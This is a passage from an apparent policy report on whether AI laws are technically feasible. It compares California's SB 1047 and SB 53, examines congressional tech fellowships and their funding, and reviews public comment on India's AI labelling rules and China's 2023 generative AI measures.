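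The group published a draft on March 18, 2025, and received more than 60 submissions. Universities, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of them. Anthropic, which develops frontier models, welcomed the emphasis on transparency. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, wanted companies to disclose enough scientific detail for outsiders to replicate their safety tests, and asked the group to encourage third-party tests before release.

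Comments diverged on compute thresholds. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, called them an excellent initial filter, provided that a capable body regularly updates the list of covered models. Others wanted the group to reject the thresholds more firmly. Every submission on the subject accepted that they have significant flaws, and the final report strengthened its criticism of using them alone. The group's most useful evidence on feasibility came from commenters who described AI auditing. They reported that evaluators had no settled standards and often could not get access to the models.

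The final report, dated June 17, 2025, sets out eight principles and takes no position on any bill, so legislators could not use it to learn whether a shutdown requirement would work. Six of its contributors, including Bommasani and Cuéllar, had helped write the Stanford paper that defined technical feasibility for AI rules. They had the expertise to go through SB 1047 clause by clause and identify which duties engineers could meet, but the report does not do this.

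The group also did not really supply the trajectory analysis that Newsom had found missing. It documented rapid change since the veto. On one test, for example, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. But it reported that experts disagreed about whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Three weeks after the report came out, Wiener added disclosure duties for frontier developers. Before a California committee hears a bill, its staff write an analysis that explains the text, sets out proposed amendments and lists supporters and opponents. The Assembly's privacy committee produced one for its hearing on July 16, 2025, and another for September 11, after further amendments. The comparison below draws on both analyses and the working group's report.

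| Provision | SB 1047 | Working group's report | SB 53, final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Compute as a first filter; company size generally a poor test | Over 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write one and take reasonable measures against critical harm | Publish safety practices | Publish a plan and follow it |
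| Full shutdown | Required before training | Not among the principles | Not among the plan's required topics |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban among the principles | No ban |
| Outside checks | Mandatory audits | Independent evaluation, with legal protection for evaluators | Disclose how far third parties were involved |
| Incidents | Developers report to the attorney general | Developers must report; users may | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may report |
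| Updating coverage | A state board issues regulations | Let both the number and the measure change | A state department advises; the legislature decides |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for repeat offences | Not among the principles | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 and SB 53 both protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. SB 53 dropped the Board of Frontier Models and the requirement that operators of computing clusters check their customers. The biggest change is that SB 1047 required developers to prevent certain outcomes, while SB 53 mostly requires them to explain what they are doing. The committee noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards for these disclosures. This removes much of the feasibility problem, because a company can truthfully describe a weak test even if nobody knows how to design a strong one.

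In July, Wiener agreed to make developers disclose whether they could promptly shut down those copies of a model that they controlled. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained that the requirement was limited to those copies because a developer cannot fully shut down a model after releasing its weights. By September, the shutdown item was no longer on the list of required disclosures. The later analysis describes the amendments only as simplifying the disclosure requirements.

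The audit requirement is a better test of whether feasibility shaped the bill, and it did. The July amendments added yearly independent audits, but only from 2030. The committee cited the working group's summary of public comments, which described an immature field without standards, and said the delay would give the auditing industry time to grow. A later start date is also what one would expect if auditors were scarce.

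The September amendments removed the audit requirement entirely. This time the committee listed the removal among changes made "to address opposition concerns", and noted that the requirement had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation. A shortage of auditors in 2025 is a good reason to wait until 2030 but a weak reason to cancel a requirement that was more than four years away, so politics better explains the removal.

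Both committee analyses mistakenly describe 10²⁶ as a number of operations *per second*, which confuses the speed of a computer with the total work of training. SB 1047 defined a large computing cluster as one capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster would need a million seconds, or nearly 12 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. The bills themselves had the unit right, so the error had no legal effect. But the analyses are written to prepare members for a vote, and they misstated the threshold that determines whom the law covers.

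### How much the report changed

The report influenced the wording of SB 53. The July text included a finding that policymakers can "simultaneously protect consumers, leverage industry expertise, and recognize leading safety practices", which comes word for word from the report's fourth principle. The committee also traced provisions of the bill to passages in the report. For example, it linked the provision letting members of the public report incidents with the working group's advice to combine mandatory and voluntary reporting.

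It is harder to show that the legislature would have chosen differently without the report. Illinois and New York were already considering bills that would make frontier developers publish safety protocols, and several large companies published them voluntarily. SB 1047 had included incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The report may still have given Wiener a reason to put disclosure at the centre of the new bill.

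Legislators found ways around advice that was inconvenient. In July the committee cited the report's doubts about compute as a reason to add a second condition, annual revenue above $100 million. Yet the report calls general measures of company size undesirable, because small firms can build powerful models. Three business groups quoted that warning to the committee in September, by which time the threshold had risen to $500 million. The report's principles were general enough that supporters of the revenue test could quote it too, since it also says that exemptions based on revenue may suit a law meant to protect start-ups.

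In 2024 Newsom objected to regulating models by cost and computation. On September 29, 2025, a year after the veto, he signed a law that uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as the vetoed bill. The report may have persuaded him that compute is acceptable as a first filter. But the new law also dropped the shutdown duty, the audits, the release ban and most of the financial exposure, and any of these changes could be why he signed.

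It seems most likely that the working group's report helped determine the law's form and that bargaining determined its strength. The report also let Wiener present the bill as advice from the governor's own experts, which made a second veto politically awkward. Technical feasibility was one reason for the 2030 date for audits, which the final law did not include.

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and there is little official evidence yet of how it works. January 2027 is the deadline for the state emergency services office's first summary of safety incidents, the attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports and the first advice on updating the thresholds. Compliance will in any case be weak evidence that ambitious duties are feasible. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, told the committee that the bill would formalise practices that the company and many other frontier developers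 already followed.

### Standing panels

Newsom created California's group when he vetoed one bill, so it could advise only on the next. A standing panel, at least in principle, is already in place when a proposal arrives.

The clearest case of influence by such a body is indirect. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the US president, recommended a system for reporting harmful events caused by AI. Bommasani and colleagues based their chapter on incident reporting partly on that recommendation, and California's SB 53 then adopted some of the chapter's advice. But some of the same people had written both the recommendation and the chapter, so the idea may have advanced more because of them than because of the committee's official standing.

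The EU's scientific panel has more formal power. Under the AI Act, it can issue a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose systemic risk despite falling below the numerical thresholds. The European Commission, which applies the Act to such models, can then consider other evidence, including test results, the size of the training data and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. Alerts address the main defect of a compute filter, which is that it can miss dangerous models. They can change which models a duty covers, but they don't show whether developers can carry out the duty.

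The United Nations General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The panel's task is to summarise research in a way that is relevant to policy without prescribing it, so it is unlikely to judge whether individual clauses are feasible. No AI rule is known to have changed on the advice of either the UN panel or the EU one.

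## Fellows and staff technologists

California's working group took almost nine months to produce eight general principles. An aide drafting a bill usually has a narrower question, such as whether a watermark survives a screenshot, and needs an answer within days. Some legislators have someone in the office who can answer it or at least knows which engineer to call. In the US Congress, this may be a fellow, a specialist who joins the staff for a year or two while an outside organisation pays the salary.

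The number of state AI bills has grown quickly. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* records fewer than 200 in 2023, more than 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. Legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 in the first part of 2026, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* reports more than 1,500 bills in only 45 states, so the two counts evidently use different definitions of an AI bill. Most bills fail. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) found that 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, about one for every 12 bills in Transformer's count.

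Members of Congress have few specialists to assess AI bills. Irwin (2026) reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign...* that in October 2026 apparently no member of the House employed a personal aide who worked only on AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was recruiting what looked like the first, a fellow for the Congress that begins in January 2027. He had already co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act, which would require leading AI companies to keep the ability to shut down or slow their models. Such a bill raises the same problem as California's SB 1047, which is that a developer can't shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

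In other House offices, AI is one of several subjects an aide handles. The aide gets most of the technical knowledge from committee staff briefings and adapts it to the member's priorities. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that aides come to him with little more than "my boss wants to do something on AI".

Congress has made expensive mistakes because it lacked technical advice. Between 2005 and 2011 it spent nearly $1 billion on a "virtual fence" of sensors, radars and cameras to help border agents spot illegal crossings. In 2007 the contractor, Boeing, told Congress that the system would use "proven technology". *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Brennan Center for Justice, 2023) reports that evidence of technical problems was available that year but apparently never came up in congressional oversight. Boeing had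 not tested the system adequately, the system did not work properly, and the programme ended in 2011. An engineer on a committee's staff could have asked Boeing for its test results.

### The fellowship programmes

In 2023, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) placed six AI fellows in the Senate for a year. Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) lists three Democratic senators, two Republican senators and the Banking Committee as their hosts. The fellows had worked in universities, federal agencies and technology companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Google. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the programme's operating funds, according to AAAS figures in Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. Scientific foundations, non-profits and individuals gave the rest.

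TechCongress, a non-profit, places engineers, computer scientists and other technologists in Congress, half with Democrats and half with Republicans. TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* explains that reviewers first read applications without names, then interview candidates twice and check references. Fellows take a three-week course on how Congress works before they interview with offices that want a fellow. Early-career fellows serve about 11 months and senior fellows 13. In 2026 TechCongress placed 15 fellows. It paid early-career fellows at an annual rate of $73,500 and senior fellows at $96,720, according to its *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*.

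The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and planned to add 35 in 2026, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*. It trains fellows and helps them find a host in Congress, a federal agency or a think tank, where they stay for one or two years. The host and the fellow decide what the fellow works on, as one of Horizon's leaders explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* For 2027, Opportunity Desk lists base salaries of $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, plus $17,000 each in place of benefits.

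The Foundation for American Innovation instead trains people who already work in government. Its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship teaches mid-career staff from Congress and the administration. The foundation also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers, with trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

In California, the state's Council on Science and Technology places scientists and engineers with doctorates in legislative offices for a year.

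### What fellows do to a bill

Fellows do much the same work as other congressional staff. They read and draft legislation, meet with interested groups, prepare hearings and write letters to agencies and companies. A technologist who reads a draft bill before it becomes public can suggest narrower wording or find a hearing witness who has built the tool the bill would require.

There is no documented case of a fellow getting an AI provision changed because it would not work. Most evidence that fellows influence AI bills comes from the fellowship programmes themselves, and it is vague. TechCongress credits its fellows with supporting Senator John Thune's AI Research, Innovation and Accountability Act of 2023, which would have required companies to assess the effects of their AI systems and self-certify the safety of riskier ones. It also presents a former fellow's work on algorithmic accountability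 for Senator Ron Wyden as a model for newcomers. It does not name a clause that a fellow found unworkable in either case. TechCongress tells applicants that it is "honestly rare" to pass legislation during a fellowship.

Journalists have not found much more. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. The Washington Examiner asked his office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill and got no response, according to its article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

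Fellows may have influence that the public record does not show, because they work under the member's direction, the member takes the credit, and offices rarely publish early drafts. If a fellow persuaded an office to drop a technically impossible requirement from a draft, the public would probably never hear of it.

Permanent committee staff in California left a better record. They published an explanation of why SB 53's proposed shutdown disclosure covered only copies under a developer's control, which is a judgement about the feasibility of one clause. But SB 1047 had contained the same limit a year earlier, so the staff may only have been explaining a choice others had made. They also got the unit of the compute threshold wrong, which a technologist would probably have caught.

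### The dispute over funding

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Politico argued that the network was pushing policymakers to focus on AI catastrophe, which might draw attention away from other worries and benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the investigation for Fortune, named OpenAI and Anthropic among those companies.

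Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, gave another $11.8 million in 2023. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* found $30.1 million in grants to Horizon in tax filings for 2022 to 2024, and the Good Ventures money was 39% of that. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" to write its own rules, and called this a conflict of interest.

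Stretton's description fits the AAAS programme better than Horizon. Five companies that AI laws would affect paid for about a third of the AAAS programme, whereas Horizon, according to fundsforNGOs, says it accepts no corporate money. Critics usually complain that Horizon's donors have strong views on AI risk. Both kinds of donor could distort advice on feasibility, but probably in opposite directions. A fellow who fears a catastrophe may overestimate companies' ability to meet a strict safety duty, while one who hopes to work for a chipmaker may underestimate it.

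Horizon replied that "we do not take or advance particular policy positions". It said it does not screen applicants for ideology and that host offices direct the fellows' work. The Washington Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A source close to Horizon said some fellows were sceptical of export controls. Some fellows have also published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

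This answers the charge that donors give fellows orders, but donors can have influence without giving orders. Horizon decides who enters the programme, and fellows bring their own views on which problems are urgent. An office with no other expert may struggle to tell a fellow's technical findings from the fellow's policy preferences. Still, the critics' evidence has the same gap as the programmes' evidence. The Washington Examiner showed that Horizon fellows had worked on export controls, which many people who worry about AI catastrophe support, but it did not trace any clause to a fellow.

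TechCongress makes its fellows sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest. The statement covers past, present and future activities and the financial interests of partners and dependents. However, about a third of fellows later take industry jobs, mostly in policy, and fellows early in their careers can't declare an employer that hasn't yet made them an offer.

### Hiring technologists directly

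Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that privately funded fellowships are broadly a good thing. But he asked why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself".

Congress could afford a technologist for each of its 535 members. At Horizon's rate for an ordinary fellow, $147,000 including the benefits payment, they would cost about $79 million a year. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation estimates that a new Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) would cost about $100 million.

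Politics and recruitment are harder problems. Kosar says voters often think Congress is overstaffed, so few politicians want to argue for more staff. Companies such as Google and Nvidia can offer salaries and shares that Congress cannot match. Kosar accepts that Congress would not get people at the cutting edge of AI, but thinks it could hire people who know far more than the average legislator.

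Several proposals are more modest than putting a technologist in every office. The 2019 study by the National Academy of Public Administration recommended that relevant committees employ their own science advisers, as they do lawyers, and that a small central office under an eminent scientist help recruit them. Yuri Beckelman, an aide to a congressman who wanted OTA back, told Thomas that the central office would be much harder to defend politically than OTA with its bipartisan board. Another option is to revive an old arrangement under which the Congressional Research Service lent its experts to committees. The Brennan Center for Justice reports that House appropriators have looked into this.

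Outside interests can still influence staff who are paid from public funds. In *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, Shaw (June 2026) reported that a technology industry non-profit had flown a dozen congressional aides to Austin, where they met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI rules. The group included aides to the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. Such aides may have nobody independent to ask whether what they heard was accurate.

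### What staff say they need

In a 2016 survey of senior congressional staff, 81% called access to high-quality, nonpartisan policy expertise "very important", but only 24% were "very satisfied" with what they had, according to the Brennan Center for Justice. The 24% excludes anyone who was only fairly satisfied. The questions were about policy expertise in general, and the survey took place before most members had to think about AI legislation.

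The National Academy of Public Administration interviewed 127 people for its study, but only 24 were current congressional staff. Some aides said they were "simply too busy to speak with the study team". The only sitting member who took part was Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who has since held technical talks with Nvidia about how to track chips. The interviewees therefore probably cared more about scientific advice than the average congressional office does.

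Thomas reports that members and staff wanted answers within hours or days, personal advice, introductions to leading experts, and detailed studies. A good fellow can provide the first three, but detailed studies need a larger team, such as the one at the Government Accountability Office.

Legislators and staff also care who employs the adviser. The Brennan Center for Justice cites research in which even the most ideological congressional staff trusted Congress's own support agencies twice as much as outside groups that shared their views. *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* reports a similar view among legislators interviewed about health policy. They supported policy fellowships, but all of them thought independent research agencies would do the most to bring evidence into lawmaking.

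### Experiments with legislators

Surveys record what people say about expertise. Two field experiments tested what legislators and their staff do when somebody offers it to them.

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. They randomly assigned each office one of six messages. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave neutral facts and a fact sheet, and a control message only introduced the think tank. Each message presented AI either as a matter of economic and technological competition or as an ethical issue. The researchers then measured who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar.

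Compared with the control message, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers concluded that the two worked equally well. These are relative increases, so if 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the control message, about 13 would have responded to either expert information or a story. The ethical and economic versions also did equally well.

Legislatures with more staff and money engaged more. Schiff and Schiff call this a dilemma, because the legislatures with the least access to information arguably need it most (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). States that had not yet legislated on AI also responded more, which is more encouraging.

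The experiment in Congress offered much more help but did not concern AI. Crowley, Scott and colleagues randomly divided 96 congressional offices into two groups for *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (2021). Trained staff met each office in the first group, asked what it needed to know about child and family policy, and arranged meetings with suitable researchers. The control group received publicly available research materials. The team then surveyed the offices and checked whether the bills each office introduced referred to research.

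Before the trial, the two groups had used research in their bills equally often. In the six months after it began, the share of offices that introduced a child or family bill with research language was 23% higher in the group that met researchers. These offices also rated research 7% more valuable for understanding issues, but no more valuable for directly informing policy decisions, which is the use that matters most when a drafter decides whether a duty is feasible.

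Neither experiment tested whether legislators judged feasibility correctly. An aide might click on a fact sheet, attend the webinar and still draft a watermark requirement that no company can meet. In the congressional trial, a bill counted as using research if it cited a study or just called for one, even if the research did not support the bill's main requirement.

The two outcomes may not be related. COMPASS's *Which state policymakers are reading your science communication emails, really?* reports that 46% of the state legislators who were sent five science emails in 2020 opened none of them. Research language in legislators' bills did not help distinguish those who opened the emails from those who didn't.

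The Brennan Center for Justice cites a study in which bills containing research language were 2.2 times as likely as others to get out of committee and 82% more likely to become law. But the research language may not have caused that success, because experienced legislators with good staff may be better both at citing research and at passing bills. A bill's passage also doesn't show that the law can be carried out.

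Researchers could run a more direct experiment by giving engineers' reviews of draft AI duties to randomly chosen legislators. Other engineers, who did not know which offices had received a review, would then judge whether companies could meet the duties in the final bills. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information*, used the same kind of random assignment to give state legislators research on pending proposals.

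### Turnover and reliance on one person

Fellows often leave before anyone knows whether their advice was right. In 2026 TechCongress fellows spent February and March finding an office, and the early-career fellows' terms ended in October, so they had seven or eight months to work on bills. A Congress lasts two years, and an agency may need even longer to write detailed rules after a law passes. By then the fellow who understood why a clause used the phrase "copies under the developer's control" may be working somewhere else. TechCongress had placed more than 130 fellows by the end of 2025, and 35 of them had become full-time congressional staff.

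An office with one technologist also depends on what that person knows. An expert on machine learning may know little about chip security or watermarks, and non-specialist colleagues are unlikely to notice a mistake the expert makes with confidence. The fellow who wrote Virginia's AI study was a doctoral student in biology and medicine. OTA sent its drafts to outside reviewers, but an aide's memo may go straight to the member. A fellow can reduce the risk by asking a second specialist to read the clause and leaving a dated note of the evidence for whoever takes over.

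Even experts in permanent jobs can lose them when control of the House changes, because the majority party hires most of the committees' experts. The few people who understand a technical bill may then have to leave at the same time.

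## Public comment on draft rules

In a public comment process, an agency or ministry publishes a draft rule or a list of questions, sets a deadline, collects written views and then decides whether to adopt, change or drop the rule. Anyone can comment, but the regular participants are companies, trade associations, campaign groups and academics. Engineers who would have to carry out a requirement can point out problems with it while the text can still change. Their employers also have money at stake, so the agency has to distinguish technical problems from objections to the cost.

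### What an agency owes a technical objection

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the procedure for most binding federal rules. The agency publishes its proposal, takes comments and issues the final rule with a statement of its reasons. Courts expect the agency to answer every significant comment, including technical objections, but don't require it to agree. They can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important problem. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), cement makers challenged a limit on dust from new plants. The Environmental Protection Agency had relied on tests at existing plants and had not answered a detailed criticism of those tests. A federal appeals court sent the standard back and told the agency to respond. The agency did, and the court upheld the standard in 1975.

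US agencies also have limited freedom to add new duties in a final rule. The rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that people could have foreseen what they needed to comment on. It normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication. None of this applies to Congress when it writes a statute, or to an agency that only asks for views.

India has no general statute of this kind. A 2014 government policy asks ministries to publish drafts for at least 30 days and to post a summary of the comments, but commenters cannot readily enforce it in court. In 2016 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made phone companies compensate customers for dropped calls, and in the same judgment urged Parliament to consider a law like the American one. In a 2026 consultation on internet rules, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) promised not to disclose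 submissions to anyone at any stage, according to Outlook Money's *Tighter Norms* (2026). The ministry wanted people to write freely, but if a company overstates its technical limits, rivals and researchers will not see the claim and so cannot correct it.

Chinese ministries must normally publish a draft rule for 30 days of public comment. Its drafters explain internally how they dealt with the main objections, but they do not have to publish that explanation. Chinese courts cannot annul a ministry's rule.

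### India's 10% label

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released draft rules on AI-generated content on October 22, 2025, and asked for comments by November 6 (Nishith Desai Associates, 2025). It later extended the deadline to November 13, which still gave the public only 22 days in total.

The draft, MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025), would have applied to any service that lets people create or alter content with AI. Services would have had to label images and videos visibly, with the label covering at least 10% of the surface. On a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel image, that is the area of a full-width band 108 pixels high. In audio, the disclosure had to come during the first 10% of the clip, which is the first 30 seconds of a five-minute recording. Services could not let users remove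 the label. Large social media platforms also had to ask users whether their uploads were synthetic and use reasonable technical measures to check the answers.

Many commenters called the 10% label impractical, although any photo editor can draw a band across a picture. BABL AI's *India's Tech Industry Urges MeitY to Adopt Flexible Rules* reports that industry executives told The Economic Times the label could be technically impractical for AI models. Storyboard18's *IGAP flags overreach in MeitY's draft deepfake regulations* reports that the think tank IGAP considered it technically unrealistic, intrusive and disproportionate. The stronger technical objections concerned what happens to the label after it is added, and the draft's other requirements.

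The Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI, told the ministry in a letter that people can remove a visible label with basic editing tools (BSA, 2025). It added that the draft seemed to offer a choice between a label and metadata (information stored inside a file) but then required either one to be visible, which ruled metadata out. It also doubted that a developer could avoid "enabling" the removal of labels, because other companies build the developer's model into products the developer does not control. According to BestMediaInfo, other industry groups warned that metadata often disappears when people share a file across platforms and that software for recognising AI content makes mistakes. The Internet and Mobile Association of India, which speaks for social media companies, called the whole draft "unimplementable" and argued that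 labelling technology was not yet reliable or interoperable (Aryan, *AI content norms unimplementable*).

BSA's letter also objected that visible labels "diminish the enjoyment and appreciation of content" and would make Indian works less competitive with foreign ones. This objection is commercial rather than technical, and it would hold even if labels worked perfectly. IT for Change (2025), a civil society group, argued that labels and user declarations would not be enough to deal with how quickly synthetic content spreads, so the duty might be feasible and still fail to achieve its purpose.

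MeitY's final rules, issued on February 10, 2026, dropped the 10% figure and required "prominent" labels instead. MyInd's *Prominent AI labels, faster takedowns* (2026) reports a senior official's explanation that technology companies had complained about losing space for content, which would make it less appealing to viewers. By this account, MeitY dropped the figure because of the commercial complaint. The official did not claim that companies were unable to produce the label.

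Feasibility better explains two other changes. The final rules require permanent metadata only "to the extent technically feasible", which fits the warnings that metadata gets lost. They also leave out AI-generated text, which is much harder to mark reliably than pictures or sound. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people use video as evidence, had asked for a narrower scope. Its paper *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) welcomed the change. But no official reason for either change is known, and a narrower rule is also cheaper for companies. WITNESS criticised the rules for not defining "technically feasible", which lets each company choose its own form of metadata that other platforms may be unable to read.

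The duty to check users' declarations remained in the final rules. LexisNexis reported that India's IT secretary, S. Krishnan, argued that the companies had the know-how to label AI content. Another senior official said that large platforms already had sophisticated detection tools, according to LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling* (2026). WITNESS disagreed, citing its own benchmark. Detectors in that benchmark gave inconsistent results across file types and contexts, so a platform that has one may still be unable to tell whether a particular video is real.

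### What the final rules added

The companies got a looser labelling requirement, but the final rules also shortened the deadlines for removing content. Nobody had been able to comment on this change because the October draft did not propose it. Platforms now have three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after a court order or government notice. For intimate images and some other sensitive material, the limit fell from 24 hours to two, according to Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026). The new deadlines cover all unlawful content, whether or not AI produced it.

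WITNESS identified two more additions. Services that offer AI tools must try to stop users from creating synthetic content that breaks any Indian law, and they may disclose a user's identity to someone who claims to be a victim. The rules took effect on February 20, which gave companies ten days to prepare.

In *India’s 2026 AI- and Content-Related Amendments to IT Rules* (2026), the technology industry association CCIA asked the government to pause the rules and reopen the consultation. Its complaint about the procedure was sound, but one of its technical examples, the lack of a standard technique for recognising AI-generated text, did not apply because the labelling duties no longer covered text.

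A government official defended the three-hour limit by saying that technology companies "certainly have the technical means" to meet it. This is true in a narrow sense, because a platform can delete a post within seconds once someone has decided to remove it. Rahil Chatterjee, a lawyer at the Indian firm Ikigai Law, told MyInd that the decision is the difficult part. There is often no immediate test of whether a post is illegal, and even police notices do not always make it clear. A company that could lose its legal immunity for being late will be tempted to delete a post before working out whether it is illegal, and faster software would not change that.

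A US agency that added such duties after the comment period would have risked a lawsuit. India's ministry instead opened a new consultation on other changes. On March 30, 2026, it proposed making its own advisories binding on platforms and at first allowed 15 days for comments. One group of academics called this inadequate in JNU's *Feedback on the Draft Information Technology* (2026).

On April 21, while that consultation was still open, the ministry proposed requiring labels to stay visible "throughout the duration of the content", according to ThePrint's *Govt pitches continuous on-screen label for AI-generated content, extends public feedback deadline* (2026). It had already given up on requiring a fixed label size. The ministry extended the deadline to May 7 so that people could respond to the new proposal.

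The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, objected that platforms may lose control of a video once users download, edit and repost it, according to CADE's *Indian digital rights group criticises latest proposed changes to IT Rules*. The foundation also warned of "consultation fatigue". By its count, more than 5,000 people had commented. The continuous label was still a proposal in early July, when The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) reported that Krishnan was considering a separate AI law. In August an official said the ministry might adopt the rule on binding advisories separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

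### Five million blocked items

The most disruptive of the February changes concerned copies of removed content. Large platforms previously had to "endeavour" to use automated tools against content they had already removed on official orders. The final rules require them to use such tools against anything "exactly identical". A single order can therefore set off a search of the whole platform, as Vengattil and Kalra (2026) explained in *What is Modi’s automated takedown law*.

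Meta restricted 41,357 items in India under local law in the second half of 2025 and 5.44 million, about 130 times as many, in the first half of 2026, according to *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026). Meta attributes the rise to automated detection of identical copies and says it is still refining the system.

The opposition Congress party's youth wing has asked the Delhi High Court to strike down the duty. Its petition lists birthday greetings, wedding invitations and tributes that Meta blocked between September and November. The petitioners say all of them carried the name or photograph of the opposition leader, Rahul Gandhi. LiveLaw, a legal news site, has brought a separate challenge after losing videos about Supreme Court proceedings. Meta opposed the Congress petition on December 3, and the court adjourned the case until January 18, 2027.

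The 5.44 million restrictions show that platforms can remove content automatically on an enormous scale, so the duty is feasible in the sense that obeying it is technically possible. The figure does not show how many restrictions were mistakes, and the court may have to consider whether platforms can remove content accurately. Software can find copies of a photograph fairly easily, but the same photograph can be unlawful in one post and harmless in another. Commenters might have raised this problem in November 2025 if the draft had included the duty.

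### China's measures on generative AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI on April 11, 2023, less than five months after the launch of ChatGPT. It accepted public comments until May 10. The final Interim Measures, published in July, were much milder than the draft and took effect on August 15.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
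|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers and providers serving the public in China | Providers serving the public; research and internal use exempt |
| Truthful output | Generated content must be true and accurate | Take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Guarantee that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective measures to improve these qualities |
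| After a fault | Filter the content and, within three months, retrain the model or take similar steps to prevent a repeat | Stop and remove illegal content promptly, correct the problem by means such as retraining, and report it |
| Security assessment | Before any public service opens | Only for services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Users' identity | Users must give their real identity | No such clause |
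| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty | No separate fine; other laws apply |

Two clauses in the draft required something no developer could deliver. A language model generates text that is probable given its training, and nobody in 2023 knew how to guarantee that all of it would be true. The retraining clause had a similar flaw, because a developer can train a model to avoid a bad answer, but a user who words the question differently may get the same answer again. A developer might retrain the model within three months and still not prevent a repeat. The final text requires only effort and improvement in both places.

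These edits are what one would expect if the regulator had listened to engineers, but it has not published the comments or a reason for each change. When it issued the final text, it spoke in general terms of balancing development with security.

Outside accounts suggest several causes for the changes. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who has traced how China makes its AI rules, described open criticism of the draft by Chinese scholars and policy analysts, and increasing official concern about economic growth and competition with the United States. The regulator had issued the draft alone, but six other bodies also signed the final version. They included the state planning commission and the science ministry, which had reasons to protect a young industry. The research exemption and the deletion of the fine have nothing to do with engineering, which suggests that the government wanted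 lighter rules in general.

The treatment of political content is also evidence that technical objections alone do not explain why the regulator relaxed its standard for truth, which was impossible to meet. The final text still forbids output that incites people to subvert state power, an equally demanding standard because developers cannot guarantee that a model will never produce such output. Technical objections probably helped with the wording, but they persuaded officials only where officials were willing to change the rule.

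### The US inquiry into downloadable models

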